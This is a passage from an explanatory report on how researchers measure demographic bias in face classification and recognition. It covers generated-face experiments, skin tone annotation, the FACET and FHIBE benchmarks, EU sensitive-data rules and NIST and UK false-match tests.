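For women, these parts were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips often looked pink or red. For men, they were the nose and forehead. Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to associate makeup with women because celebrities wear so much makeup in photographs. They also cite measurements showing that lips and cheekbones differ on average between women of European and African descent, so a classifier trained mostly on European faces might miss the cues in African ones.

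This is the weakest step in the study. The method needs access to a network's internals, so the researchers applied it to a network they had trained themselves, which was right for only 70.5% of darker-skinned women. The method also shows what is enough for a face to be labelled "female", which does not necessarily explain why some women were labelled "male". The researchers did not edit lips or remove makeup to see whether the labels changed.

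### Why a shortage in the training data is still possible

Muthukumar and colleagues set out to build a classifier that ignores skin colour, hoping to reduce companies' need for diverse training data. They found that IBM's classifier already nearly ignored it, and ended by calling for more diverse data, covering different professions, cultures and incomes as well as ethnicities.

Skin colour hardly affects the label, and darker-skinned women were too rare in the training data. These two findings are compatible because a group missing from the data can also differ in other features that the classifier uses. Suppose the fruit packer's green apples also have a different shape from the red ones. A classifier trained on few green apples has seen few apples of that shape. If the packer digitally recolours a red apple green, the apple keeps its familiar shape, so the classifier may judge it correctly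 while still failing on real green apples. Similarly, a photo collection with few African women lacks many of their hairstyles and face shapes, and recolouring a photo of a Swedish parliamentarian does not add them.

So the luminance test cannot rule out a shortage in the training data. Ruling that out requires a retraining experiment, and Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, came close to one. They trained five neural networks on the race-balanced FairFace dataset. All five did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%. One network performed badly on women of every race. The other four averaged about 83% for Black women and 92% for White women. Kärkkäinen and Joo had found almost no gap between White and non-White people after training on the same dataset, but averaging all non-White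 groups together can hide a high error rate in one of them.

Krishnan and colleagues then trained four of the networks on UTKFace, a smaller dataset in which 59% of the faces are male. Average accuracy for Black women fell from 73% to 61%, which they took as evidence that skewed data widen the gaps. The gap between men and women did widen, but accuracy for White women fell about as much, from 83% to 70%. The training data from UTKFace also included slightly more Black women (1,134) than White women (1,117).

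The study does show that roughly equal numbers were not enough to remove the gap. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that face shape may be a reason. When a program sorted women's faces into two clusters by the positions of 68 facial landmarks, 96.8% of Black women fell into one cluster and 63.2% of other women into the other. The landmarks of Black men and Black women were also hard to tell apart. These results compare whole groups, so they do not establish that the women with those face shapes were the ones misclassified.

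### Generated faces that differ in one attribute

Another way to change hair and leave the rest of a face alone is to generate the faces. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, did this with StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a face. Nearby lists give similar faces, so small changes to the numbers produce gradual changes in appearance. The method has five steps:

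1. The researchers generated 5,000 random faces, and people recruited online rated their skin colour, hair length, gender, age, facial hair, makeup, smile and realism.
2. For each attribute of the face, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the numbers. The model gives a direction in which to move the numbers, for instance to lengthen the hair.
3. They adjusted each direction so that moving along it would leave the predictions for the other attributes unchanged. Without this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
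4. From a random starting face, they generated every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. The eight matched faces form a "transect", and the researchers made 1,000 of them.
5. People rated all 8,000 new faces as well. These ratings supplied the expected answers, so if the researchers had aimed for a woman but the raters saw a man, the expected answer was "male".

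Five people rated each attribute of each face, producing 520,000 ratings in about ten hours. The researchers removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335.

All four authors had positions at Amazon Web Services, which sells Rekognition. They trained two classifiers of the same design, one on FairFace and one on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. They did not test commercial products, partly because vendors can change them without notice.

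On portraits of parliamentarians, both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial ones had. On the generated faces, they made more errors on women with short hair, but skin tone had no consistent effect among faces of the same gender and hair length. To separate the influences further, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the classifier misclassifies a face, each x records whether the face has a certain attribute, and each β measures how that attribute changes the odds of an error when the other attributes stay fixed. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had clear effects, but the effect of skin colour was negligible.

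Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of people in the portraits. By their measure, which was evidently stricter than the one Muthukumar and colleagues used, very few of the lighter-skinned women had short hair. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man will therefore make most of its errors on darker-skinned women, and those errors will seem to be caused by skin color. The results on portraits suggest adding darker-skinned women to the training data, but Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children and teenagers.

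They did not retrain a classifier to test that advice, and it may not be enough. The light and dark versions of a generated face are meant to be otherwise alike, so the test cannot detect errors caused by features that are common among real darker-skinned women and rare among others. Such features may well exist, since IBM's classifier did worse on darker-skinned women even when hair length was the same.

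The editing also changed features it was not meant to change. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may be why long hair did not seem to increase errors on men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which could have made the darker-skinned women easier to classify. Nobody had rated the images for earrings, so the regression could not correct for them.

### From gender labels to face recognition

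*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) names hairstyle as a main reason that both gender classification and face recognition are less accurate for women. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan extended the generated-face method to recognition, testing models on pairs of pictures.

Generated pictures don't show real people, so the expected answer again had to come from human judgement. Nine people rated each pair on a scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five.

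The researchers began with 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, with a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (Black, East Asian and White). They then varied pose, lighting, age and expression to produce 10,200 pictures. They combined these into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two different people of the same race and gender.

All three research models tested had their lowest error rates on White men and women, but the group with the highest error rate varied. All three did worst on Black men when the pictures in a pair differed in age, and one model did much worse on Black women than on any other group when the pictures differed in pose.

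This is consistent with the finding that skin tone has little effect, because Liang and colleagues changed a face's apparent race as a whole, including its shape. Their experiment therefore gives weaker evidence about which feature is responsible than about whether the models serve some groups worse. They also used an automatic classifier to label race and gender when finding the directions of change. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided this, because a classifier's own biases can affect the faces.

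### The generator has skewed training data too

The face generator's training data are a weak point of this approach. StyleGAN2 was trained on the 70,000 photographs in Flickr-Faces-HQ. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, had people label a random sample of 1,000 of these photographs and found that 69% showed white people and 4% showed Black people.

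They then trained a close relative of StyleGAN2 on sets with 20%, 50% or 80% Black faces. The generated faces had about the same mix as each training set. But many users turn on truncation, a setting that reduces variety to make pictures look better. With strong truncation, the share of Black faces produced by the generator trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ fell from 4% to zero.

Image quality also depended on the training mix. None of the 25 generated pictures of white people that raters found most realistic came from the generator trained mostly on Black faces. But that generator produced more than half of the 25 top-rated pictures of Black people, after adjusting for how many each generator had made. The raters may have been biased, since they preferred real photographs of white people to real photographs of Black people in 55.2% of comparisons.

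A skewed image generator can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. If the generator renders darker faces badly, the flaws may cause errors that real photographs would not. If it produces only a narrow range of darker faces, the test may leave out those the classifier gets wrong. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human ratings to steer the generator towards darker faces and to discard unrealistic ones. This helps with the number and quality of darker faces, but it cannot add hairstyles or face shapes that the generator never learned. Their finding about skin tone therefore applies to the faces that StyleGAN2 can produce, and a shortage of darker-skinned women in its training data could hide the effects of the same shortage in the classifier's training data.

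### Tests with newer image generators

Newer generators allow more kinds of edit, but they often change more than the user asked for. *CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) used diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, along with older editing tools, to make pairs of faces meant to differ in one of 20 attributes, such as sunglasses or darker skin. Automatic checkers found 26,733 pairs in which the intended change had worked and the face looked natural, but the other attributes had stayed the same in only 11,821 of these. When the researchers kept the faulty pairs, the measured error rates of six face recognition systems rose for most combinations of attribute and group. An evaluator who skipped the check would have wrongly attributed those extra errors to the intended change.

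The success rate also varied between groups, with edits to darken skin passing the checks 76% of the time for Indian women, 26% for White women and 10% for East Asian women. The checkers contributed to these differences, since the skin-tone checker was right less than half the time on East Asian women.

Among the pairs that passed, changing skin tone did not stop Amazon's Rekognition from recognising the same person, and it had only a small effect on the other five systems. This agrees with the earlier results on gender labels. But each pair showed one person before and after an edit, so the test could not measure how often a system confuses two different people.

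In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) combined two types of generator and attributed 42% of the remaining differences between groups in face recognition to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. Those shares add up to 100%, so the calculation attributes none of the remaining differences to face shape or training data. Liang and colleagues had found that lighting affected recognition less than pose and expression did.

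Other researchers now edit real photographs instead of generating whole faces, which avoids some of the artificiality. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to change the apparent race and gender of people in 48 photographs while keeping their clothes, pose and background. They then asked models that process text and images to judge the people. The models often recommended different salaries for people with the same job and biography, and the size and direction of the differences varied with the model and the occupation. This is not a known-answer test, because no salary is correct for a given face, but the recommendations should have been the same.

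Chen and colleagues also compared their edited photographs with an older set of ordinary ones, in which clothes and background vary too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's salary estimates for Black people departed from its overall pattern about five times as much on the ordinary photographs as on the edited ones. Much of the apparent effect of a person's face may therefore come from clothes and background, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

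Chen and colleagues warn that the new editor can change a person's apparent age or expression along with race, so their results do not strictly isolate one cause. They repeated one of their tests with other editors and found similar patterns, so the result is less likely to be due to the quirks of a single editor.

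## Building a test set that represents skin tones and genders

Edited and generated faces help researchers find out what a classifier responds to. To measure how often it fails on real people, they need photographs of real people. They have to decide how many people of each skin tone and gender to include and how to record these traits.

### Two meanings of "representative"

A proportional sample gives each subgroup the same share of the test set as it has in the population, while an equal sample gives every subgroup the same number of people. People call both "representative", but a proportional sample is better for estimating the overall error rate, and an equal sample is better for comparing subgroups.

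Suppose an evaluator can test 2,000 people from ten subgroups, which make up 40, 20, 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2% of the population. The classifier misclassifies 10% of people in one of the 3% subgroups and 2% of everyone else. The table shows the 95% Wilson intervals for the error rates, assuming the observed rates equal the true ones.

| Subgroup | Sample | People | Errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
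| Rare (3% of population) | Proportional | 60 | 6 | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| Rare (3% of population) | Equal | 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| Largest (40% of population) | Proportional | 800 | 16 | 1.2% to 3.2% |
| Largest (40% of population) | Equal | 200 | 4 | 0.8% to 5.0% |

With 60 people from the rare subgroup, the evaluator can tell that the classifier does worse on that subgroup, but the error rate could be between 5% and 20%. Including 200 people from the subgroup makes this interval about half as wide, but makes the result for the largest subgroup less precise.

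The equal sample also distorts the overall score. It contains 56 errors in 2,000 cases, or 2.8%, because the rare subgroup makes up a tenth of the sample. To recover the population average, the evaluator multiplies each subgroup's error rate e by its share of the population w and adds up the results:

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀ = 0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 2% = 2.24%

This average has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for the proportional sample, because 200 people now account for 40% of the weight. The evaluator also needs to know the population shares, which can be hard to find for skin tone. A compromise is to guarantee each subgroup a minimum, say 100 people, and fill the remaining places in proportion to the population.

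An evaluator who recruited at random would have to approach about 6,700 people to find 200 from a subgroup that makes up 3% of the population. Recruiting where the subgroup is common takes less effort but can introduce other differences between subgroups. In the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, for example, skin type nearly coincided with continent. Making the subgroups equal in size does not remove these differences, so the evaluator should also record attributes such as hair length.

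Combining attributes quickly shrinks the subgroups. Ten skin tones, two genders and three age groups make 60 subgroups, which leaves about 33 people in each.

### Three ways of recording skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale was developed in 1975 to predict how easily a patient's skin would burn during ultraviolet treatment. It originally had four types, based on a person's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023, *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*). Types V and VI were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Annotators who sort photographs by Fitzpatrick type are therefore judging colour with a scale designed to predict sunburn. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (2024) reports that the types assigned by the Fitzpatrick questionnaire are only weakly associated with a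 visual colour scale.

The Monk Skin Tone scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten colour swatches from light to dark. An annotator picks the swatch that best matches the person's skin. Google has adopted the scale to check its image products.

*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales with readings from a colorimeter, which measures colour at the skin's surface. Weir and colleagues recruited 64 patients, with roughly equal numbers of each Fitzpatrick type, and examined several places on each patient's body. Skin with the same Monk tone had more similar measured colours than skin with the same Fitzpatrick type. This comparison somewhat favoured the Monk scale, because each patient had one Fitzpatrick type but a separate Monk tone for each place. However, Fitzpatrick types also did worst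 by the main measure at most places when each place was analysed separately. Neither scale divided the measured colours cleanly, and Weir and colleagues point out that nobody has publicly documented how the Monk tones were chosen or spaced.

The third approach is to compute skin colour from the pixels of the photograph. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

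L* is lightness and b* is the position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. If b* is 15, skin with a lightness of 60 has an angle of 34°. If brighter light raises the lightness to 70, the angle rises to 53°, although the person has not changed. The formula also leaves out the balance between red and green, and *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) attributes systematic errors to this omission.

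Computing the angle is easy and repeatable, but it works badly on ordinary photographs. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), colour meter readings of facial lightness formed two distinct peaks, one for people who described themselves as Black and one for those who described themselves as White. Lightness values computed from photographs of faces overlapped considerably between the two groups. Weir and colleagues found almost no agreement between colorimeter readings and angles computed from close-up skin images, with a correlation of 0.00 to 0.19 depending on the lighting mode. Repeated colorimeter readings agreed almost perfectly (0.98), but the device can only be used when the person is present.

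### How far annotators agree

How closely annotators agree on skin tone depends on the measure. Matias and colleagues had two annotators check the Monk scale tones that a third had given to 1,000 people. Pairs of annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but they were within one step of each other 88% of the time. The intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between people with the disagreements about each person, was 0.94 out of 1. The researchers had selected 100 people for each tone, and a range that wide raises the correlation.

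The most thorough study is by Schumann and colleagues, who mostly worked at Google and included Monk. They photographed 19 people in good and poor lighting, and Monk chose the expected labels. Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then labelled the pictures, with five people in each country labelling each one. The median label was within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. On average it was 0.78 steps away in both good and poor lighting.

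But annotators in different countries used the scale differently. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India tended to place one subject at tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to place the same subject at 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for each image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. They consider five enough for well-lit images.

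In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement. Three annotators rated facial images of 90 patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. The intraclass correlation was 0.66 for the Fitzpatrick scale and 0.64 for the Monk scale, with intervals that reached down to 0.02. The annotators largely agreed on which patients were darker but disagreed on where to place them on the scale.

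Agreement may be low partly because the images showed only a patch of forehead or cheek. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that annotators agree more when they see a whole face. The patients' skin tones also varied less than those in the other two studies, which lowers the correlation.

Cu and colleagues also asked the patients to rate themselves. Patients who chose the light end of a scale tended to get darker ratings from the annotators, and those who chose the dark end tended to get lighter ones. The researchers suggest that annotators prefer the middle of the scale. Some of this pattern would appear even without that preference, because patients who rate themselves too dark by mistake will on average get lighter ratings from others. The patients also rated themselves without a mirror or photograph.

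### How lighting shifts the label

People can only partly allow for lighting when they judge skin tone. Weir and colleagues' raters chose Monk tones from photographs taken in white light that were on average 0.70 steps lighter than those chosen in person. With cross-polarised light, which reduces glare, the labels were 0.15 steps darker. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step. Matias and colleagues note a far larger shift in intense light, which can make a person with the darkest Monk tone look like tone 3.

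Random annotation mistakes make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 10% on darker-skinned people and 2% on lighter-skinned people, the groups are equally large, and annotators put 15% of each group in the other one. The measured rates are then 8.8% and 3.2%, so the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 5.6.

Mistakes caused by lighting can have the opposite effect. In a dim photograph, a lighter-skinned person may look darker and the classifier may be more likely to fail. The evaluator would then count errors caused by poor light as errors on darker skin. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can follow Matias and colleagues and judge each person's skin tone from several photographs, instead of labelling each photograph separately. The evaluator can also compare only the two ends of the scale, since a one-step mistake will not turn tone 2 into tone 9.

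### Self-reported and guessed gender

For gender, the evaluator can ask the people in the photographs their gender or have annotators guess it. Schumann and colleagues say the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to test. Self-reports suit a test of how well a system serves users with different identities, while guesses suit a test of how it treats people who look a certain way.

Labeling people's gender by strangers' guesses instead of their own accounts can reverse the expected answer. Suppose strangers usually take a woman for a man. A gender classifier that labels her "male" is wrong by her own account, but a test based on the strangers' guesses would count that label as correct.

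If the only labels are "male" and "female", neither is correct for non-binary people. An evaluator who leaves them out or assigns them to one of the two groups cannot measure how often the system fails on them. A third category helps only if it contains enough people. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set from Meta in which annotators judged "perceived gender presentation" and could choose an option outside the binary. They chose it for 95 of about 50,000 people. This is not a count of the non-binary people in the pictures, since many of them may look like men or women to a stranger.

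Self-reports can also be inaccurate. For its test set FHIBE, Sony asked people for their pronouns and let them answer "prefer not to say". Stating one's pronouns can lead to discrimination in some countries, so participants could choose whichever category they considered safe to publish. Some may therefore have given a safe answer instead of an accurate one, and nobody can check the answers against the photographs.

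### FACET: labelling photographs that already exist

FACET tests general image models, such as those that find people in a picture or identify what those people are doing. It has 32,000 images from SA-1B, a large collection Meta had assembled earlier. Gustafson and colleagues chose 52 categories of people, mainly based on occupations and pastimes, such as nurses, guitarists and skateboarders, and used captions and tags to find candidate images. They did not use image models for this because the models' biases could have skewed the selection.

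Trained annotators then worked in stages:

1. They discarded images without a suitable person, about 80% of the candidates.
2. They drew a box around each person who fitted a category.
3. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone. Each chose at least two neighbouring Monk tones, and the dataset records how often they chose each tone.
4. They labelled perceived gender presentation, age group, hair, lighting and other visible attributes.
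5. For some images, they marked which of the existing outlines belonged to a person, hair or clothing.

Gustafson and colleagues kept the annotators' uncertainty in the data by recording a spread of tones. For 37% of the people, however, at least some annotators could not determine a skin tone.

FACET does not sample groups equally or in proportion to a known population. Annotators saw 67% of the people as male and 21% as female. They included tone 4 among the labels for 54% of people and tone 10 for only 3%. The dataset is so large that this 3% is still more than 1,000 people, enough for a fairly precise error rate. Smaller subgroups have too few people for that. An average category has about 960 people. If the attributes were independent, about 29 of them would have tone 10 among their labels, and only six of those would be women.

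Gustafson and colleagues used FACET to test Faster R-CNN, a widely used older model that draws boxes around objects. They counted a box as correct if it overlapped enough with the one a person drew, measuring overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With a required overlap of 0.5, the model found 98.4% of people labelled with tone 1 (the lightest) and 96.5% of those labelled with tone 10 (the darkest). With a required overlap of 0.75, it found 85.0% and 80.4%. The model therefore seldom missed anyone, but it located darker-skinned people less precisely.

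The gap also depended on hair. At the stricter setting, the model found 87.8% of bald people with the three lightest tones and 77.5% of those with the three darkest. For people with straight hair, the figures were 84.8% and 85.6%.

Meta forbids using the annotations for training, which should help keep the expected answers out of the models that FACET tests. However, the images come from a collection that developers can use.

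### FHIBE: photographs from people who agreed to the test

Sony AI, a research division of Sony, built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) from new photographs. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from more than 80 countries and areas, and is meant for testing systems on tasks such as face detection, face verification and estimating body posture. In *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), project leader Alice Xiang says that developers lacked ethically sourced images for checking their systems, and that some therefore did not check at all.

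*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony built the benchmark. Four outside companies recruited adults, who submitted photographs taken with their own cameras or phones. The cameras had to date from 2011 or later, and Sony rejected pictures with filters or heavy blur. Participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, natural skin tone and the skin tone visible in the photograph. Having both tones lets an evaluator separate a person's colouring from the effects of light. Participants also recorded the weather, lighting and setting. Annotators added the expected answers for the image tasks, such as the outline of each body and the positions of facial features.

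Sony aimed for nearly equal numbers of images in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. It removed images at random from groups with too many, but could not fill the groups with too few. The resulting test set is roughly balanced by pronouns and visible skin colour. Younger people and those with African or Asian ancestry are overrepresented, while older people and those with lighter skin are underrepresented. This imbalance is nearly the reverse of that in the older face benchmarks.

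Even an equal split would have given each of the 50 groups only about 40 people. For a group of 40 with an error rate of 10%, the confidence interval runs from 4% to 23%. Having several images of each person does not solve this, because images of the same person are not independent. Comparisons between broader groups, such as all people with the same pronouns, are much more reliable.

Recruitment also shaped the sample. Participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under sanctions, and four US states, including Illinois and Texas, which have strict laws on biometric data.

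### The price of consent

Everyone identifiable in FHIBE signed a consent form. Sony told participants that it would publish their pictures and that others might misuse them, for instance to make deepfakes. Participants received at least their country's minimum hourly wage. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000. The total is about $74 per image, not counting the cost of work by the 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The 2018 study used parliamentary portraits that were free to download.

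Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony issues a new version without their pictures, and users must delete the old one. Withdrawal cannot undo results or software that others have already produced. This policy gives participants control, but it makes repeated tests harder to compare, because a change in a model's error rate between two versions may come partly from the different set of people. Evaluators should therefore record which version they used.

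Sony also limits how people may use FHIBE. Users may not train AI systems on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. They may not use it to predict anyone's gender or ethnicity, or to evaluate systems for biometric categorisation or law enforcement. Researchers therefore could not use FHIBE to repeat the 2018 test of gender classifiers or to audit face recognition made for the police.

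### Why testing by ethnicity needs sensitive data

To find out whether a system fails more often on one ethnic group, an evaluator has to know which people belong to it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts data that reveal ethnic origin among the "special categories" of personal data and restricts their use. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the GDPR had no specific EU-wide exemption for detecting bias. A company with a duty not to discriminate could therefore struggle to obtain the data that would reveal discrimination. Recording skin tone instead of ethnicity may not avoid this difficulty. Hutiri and Hoag list skin tone among FHIBE's sensitive data.

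Sony chose explicit consent, which is one way to use such data lawfully. The EU's AI Act offers another. Its original Article 10(5) let providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and put a broader rule in a new Article 4a. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of high-risk systems may still use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of other AI systems and models may now do so too, as may deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. For these newly included groups, the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to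 illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on the rule must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
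- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

An organisation that collects ethnicity data to correct a recruitment system cannot later use the data for advertising. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives this example for the original rule, and the new rule has the same restriction.

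The conditions suit a company's internal test better than a public benchmark. A company cannot share the data with outside researchers under this rule, and if it deletes the data after fixing the system, it cannot repeat the test on the system's next version. Article 4a also covers only providers and deployers, so independent auditors like Buolamwini and Gebru would need another legal basis, such as consent.

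The European Parliament and Council justify the wider permission by noting that systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate, for example when they assess applications for permits or licences. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the EU's data protection authorities raised privacy concerns about the proposed extension in January 2026. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, lists sensitive data among the areas where the final text weakens or complicates safeguards. The six conditions also apply to the new users, but many more organisations may now hold sensitive data, and each must at first judge for itself whether it strictly needs the data.

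Article 4a already allows testing for bias with sensitive data, but the duty to look for bias comes later. Providers of high-risk systems will have to detect, prevent and correct harmful bias in their data from 2 December 2027 if the system has a use listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 if it is in a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device. Article 4a does not require anyone else to test for bias.

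## Face matching: false matches by ethnicity and sex

Face matching software estimates whether two photographs show the same person. The gender classifiers in *Gender Shades* do a different job, although people often cited their errors as evidence against face matching. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured the errors of face matching itself and found that false matches were much more common in some groups than in others. The expected answers in such a test are unusually reliable because they come from identity records rather than from someone's judgment of the face.

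### Similarity scores and thresholds

A matching algorithm uses a neural network to turn a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. The developer trains the network on photographs labelled by identity, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The trained network can also process photographs of people who were not in the training data. The algorithm computes a similarity score from two lists and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator.

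One-to-one matching compares two photographs, such as a passport picture and a picture of the traveller who presents the passport. One-to-many matching compares one photograph, called the probe, with every picture in a database and returns the most similar faces, called candidates.

A false positive links pictures of two different people, and a false negative fails to link two pictures of the same person. A higher threshold for declaring a match gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. In a police search, a false positive harms someone whose picture happens to be in the database, because that person may become a suspect.

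Evaluators of one-to-many matching use two main rates:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold.
- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.

The first rate usually rises with the size of the database. Suppose each comparison with a wrong person has a probability q of passing the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, a search of N pictures returns at least one false candidate with probability

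1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in ten million, the formula gives 1.8% for 180,000 pictures and 85% for 19 million. It is only a rough guide, because real comparisons are not independent and Grother and colleagues found a few algorithms whose rate hardly changed with database size.

Some investigators use no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search. The false positive identification rate is therefore 100% for every group, and the outcome depends on the people who review the list.

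### What NIST found in 2019

NIST tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

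Grother and colleagues applied the same threshold to everyone, as nearly all real systems do. Most academic studies instead compared false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, which Grother and colleagues argued hides differences in false positives. Those differences turned out to be the larger problem, since false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

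In the application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. In one-to-one matching, women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

Which groups had more false negatives depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, which police take under standardised conditions, Black people had the lowest rate. In hurried photographs taken at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Better cameras and lighting would therefore probably narrow the gap in false negatives. They would do less to narrow the gaps in false positives, because these were large even in high-quality photographs.

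A number of algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces that were sometimes lower than on white faces. This makes it unlikely that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. Grother and colleagues treated a developer's location as a stand-in for the faces in its training data, and called the finding potentially important for reducing the gaps in false positive rates.

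But NIST had not seen the training data, so this shows only that the errors fit what the data presumably contained. Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers chose whichever network design worked best on East Asian test faces. NIST did not retrain any algorithms or try to explain its results. It also did not relate the errors to skin tone, partly because software that estimates skin tone might itself work less well on some groups.

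Some one-to-many algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia and one from the Japanese company NEC, had no detectable gap in false positives. The NEC algorithm was also the most accurate in the test on many measures. Grother and colleagues noted that a one-to-many system can use its database to reduce such gaps, which a system that compares only two photographs cannot do. More diverse training data are therefore only one possible remedy.

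### NIST's tests in 2026

NIST has continued to test new algorithms, and the 2019 figures no longer describe the products on sale. However, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that differences between demographic groups had persisted even though the ranking of one-to-one algorithms had changed. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, August 2026) described narrowing accuracy gaps between vendors in the one-to-many test, rather than between demographic groups.

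CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, quotes a figure from the Federation of American Scientists. With the system that performed best as of March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These groups differ in region, sex and age at once, so the gap between broader groups would be smaller. The ratio also doesn't show how often the errors happen.

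### The UK police database

British police use one-to-many matching to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and social media. They search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reports that forces run about 25,000 searches a month with a Cognitec algorithm. A trained operator reviews the possible matches, and an investigating officer then checks any that the operator confirms.

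The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity and gender. The testers mixed the volunteers' pictures into about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures they had left out.

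With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results with a threshold. The second column gives the share of searches that found the right person, and the others give false positive identification rates, all in per cent.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
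| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
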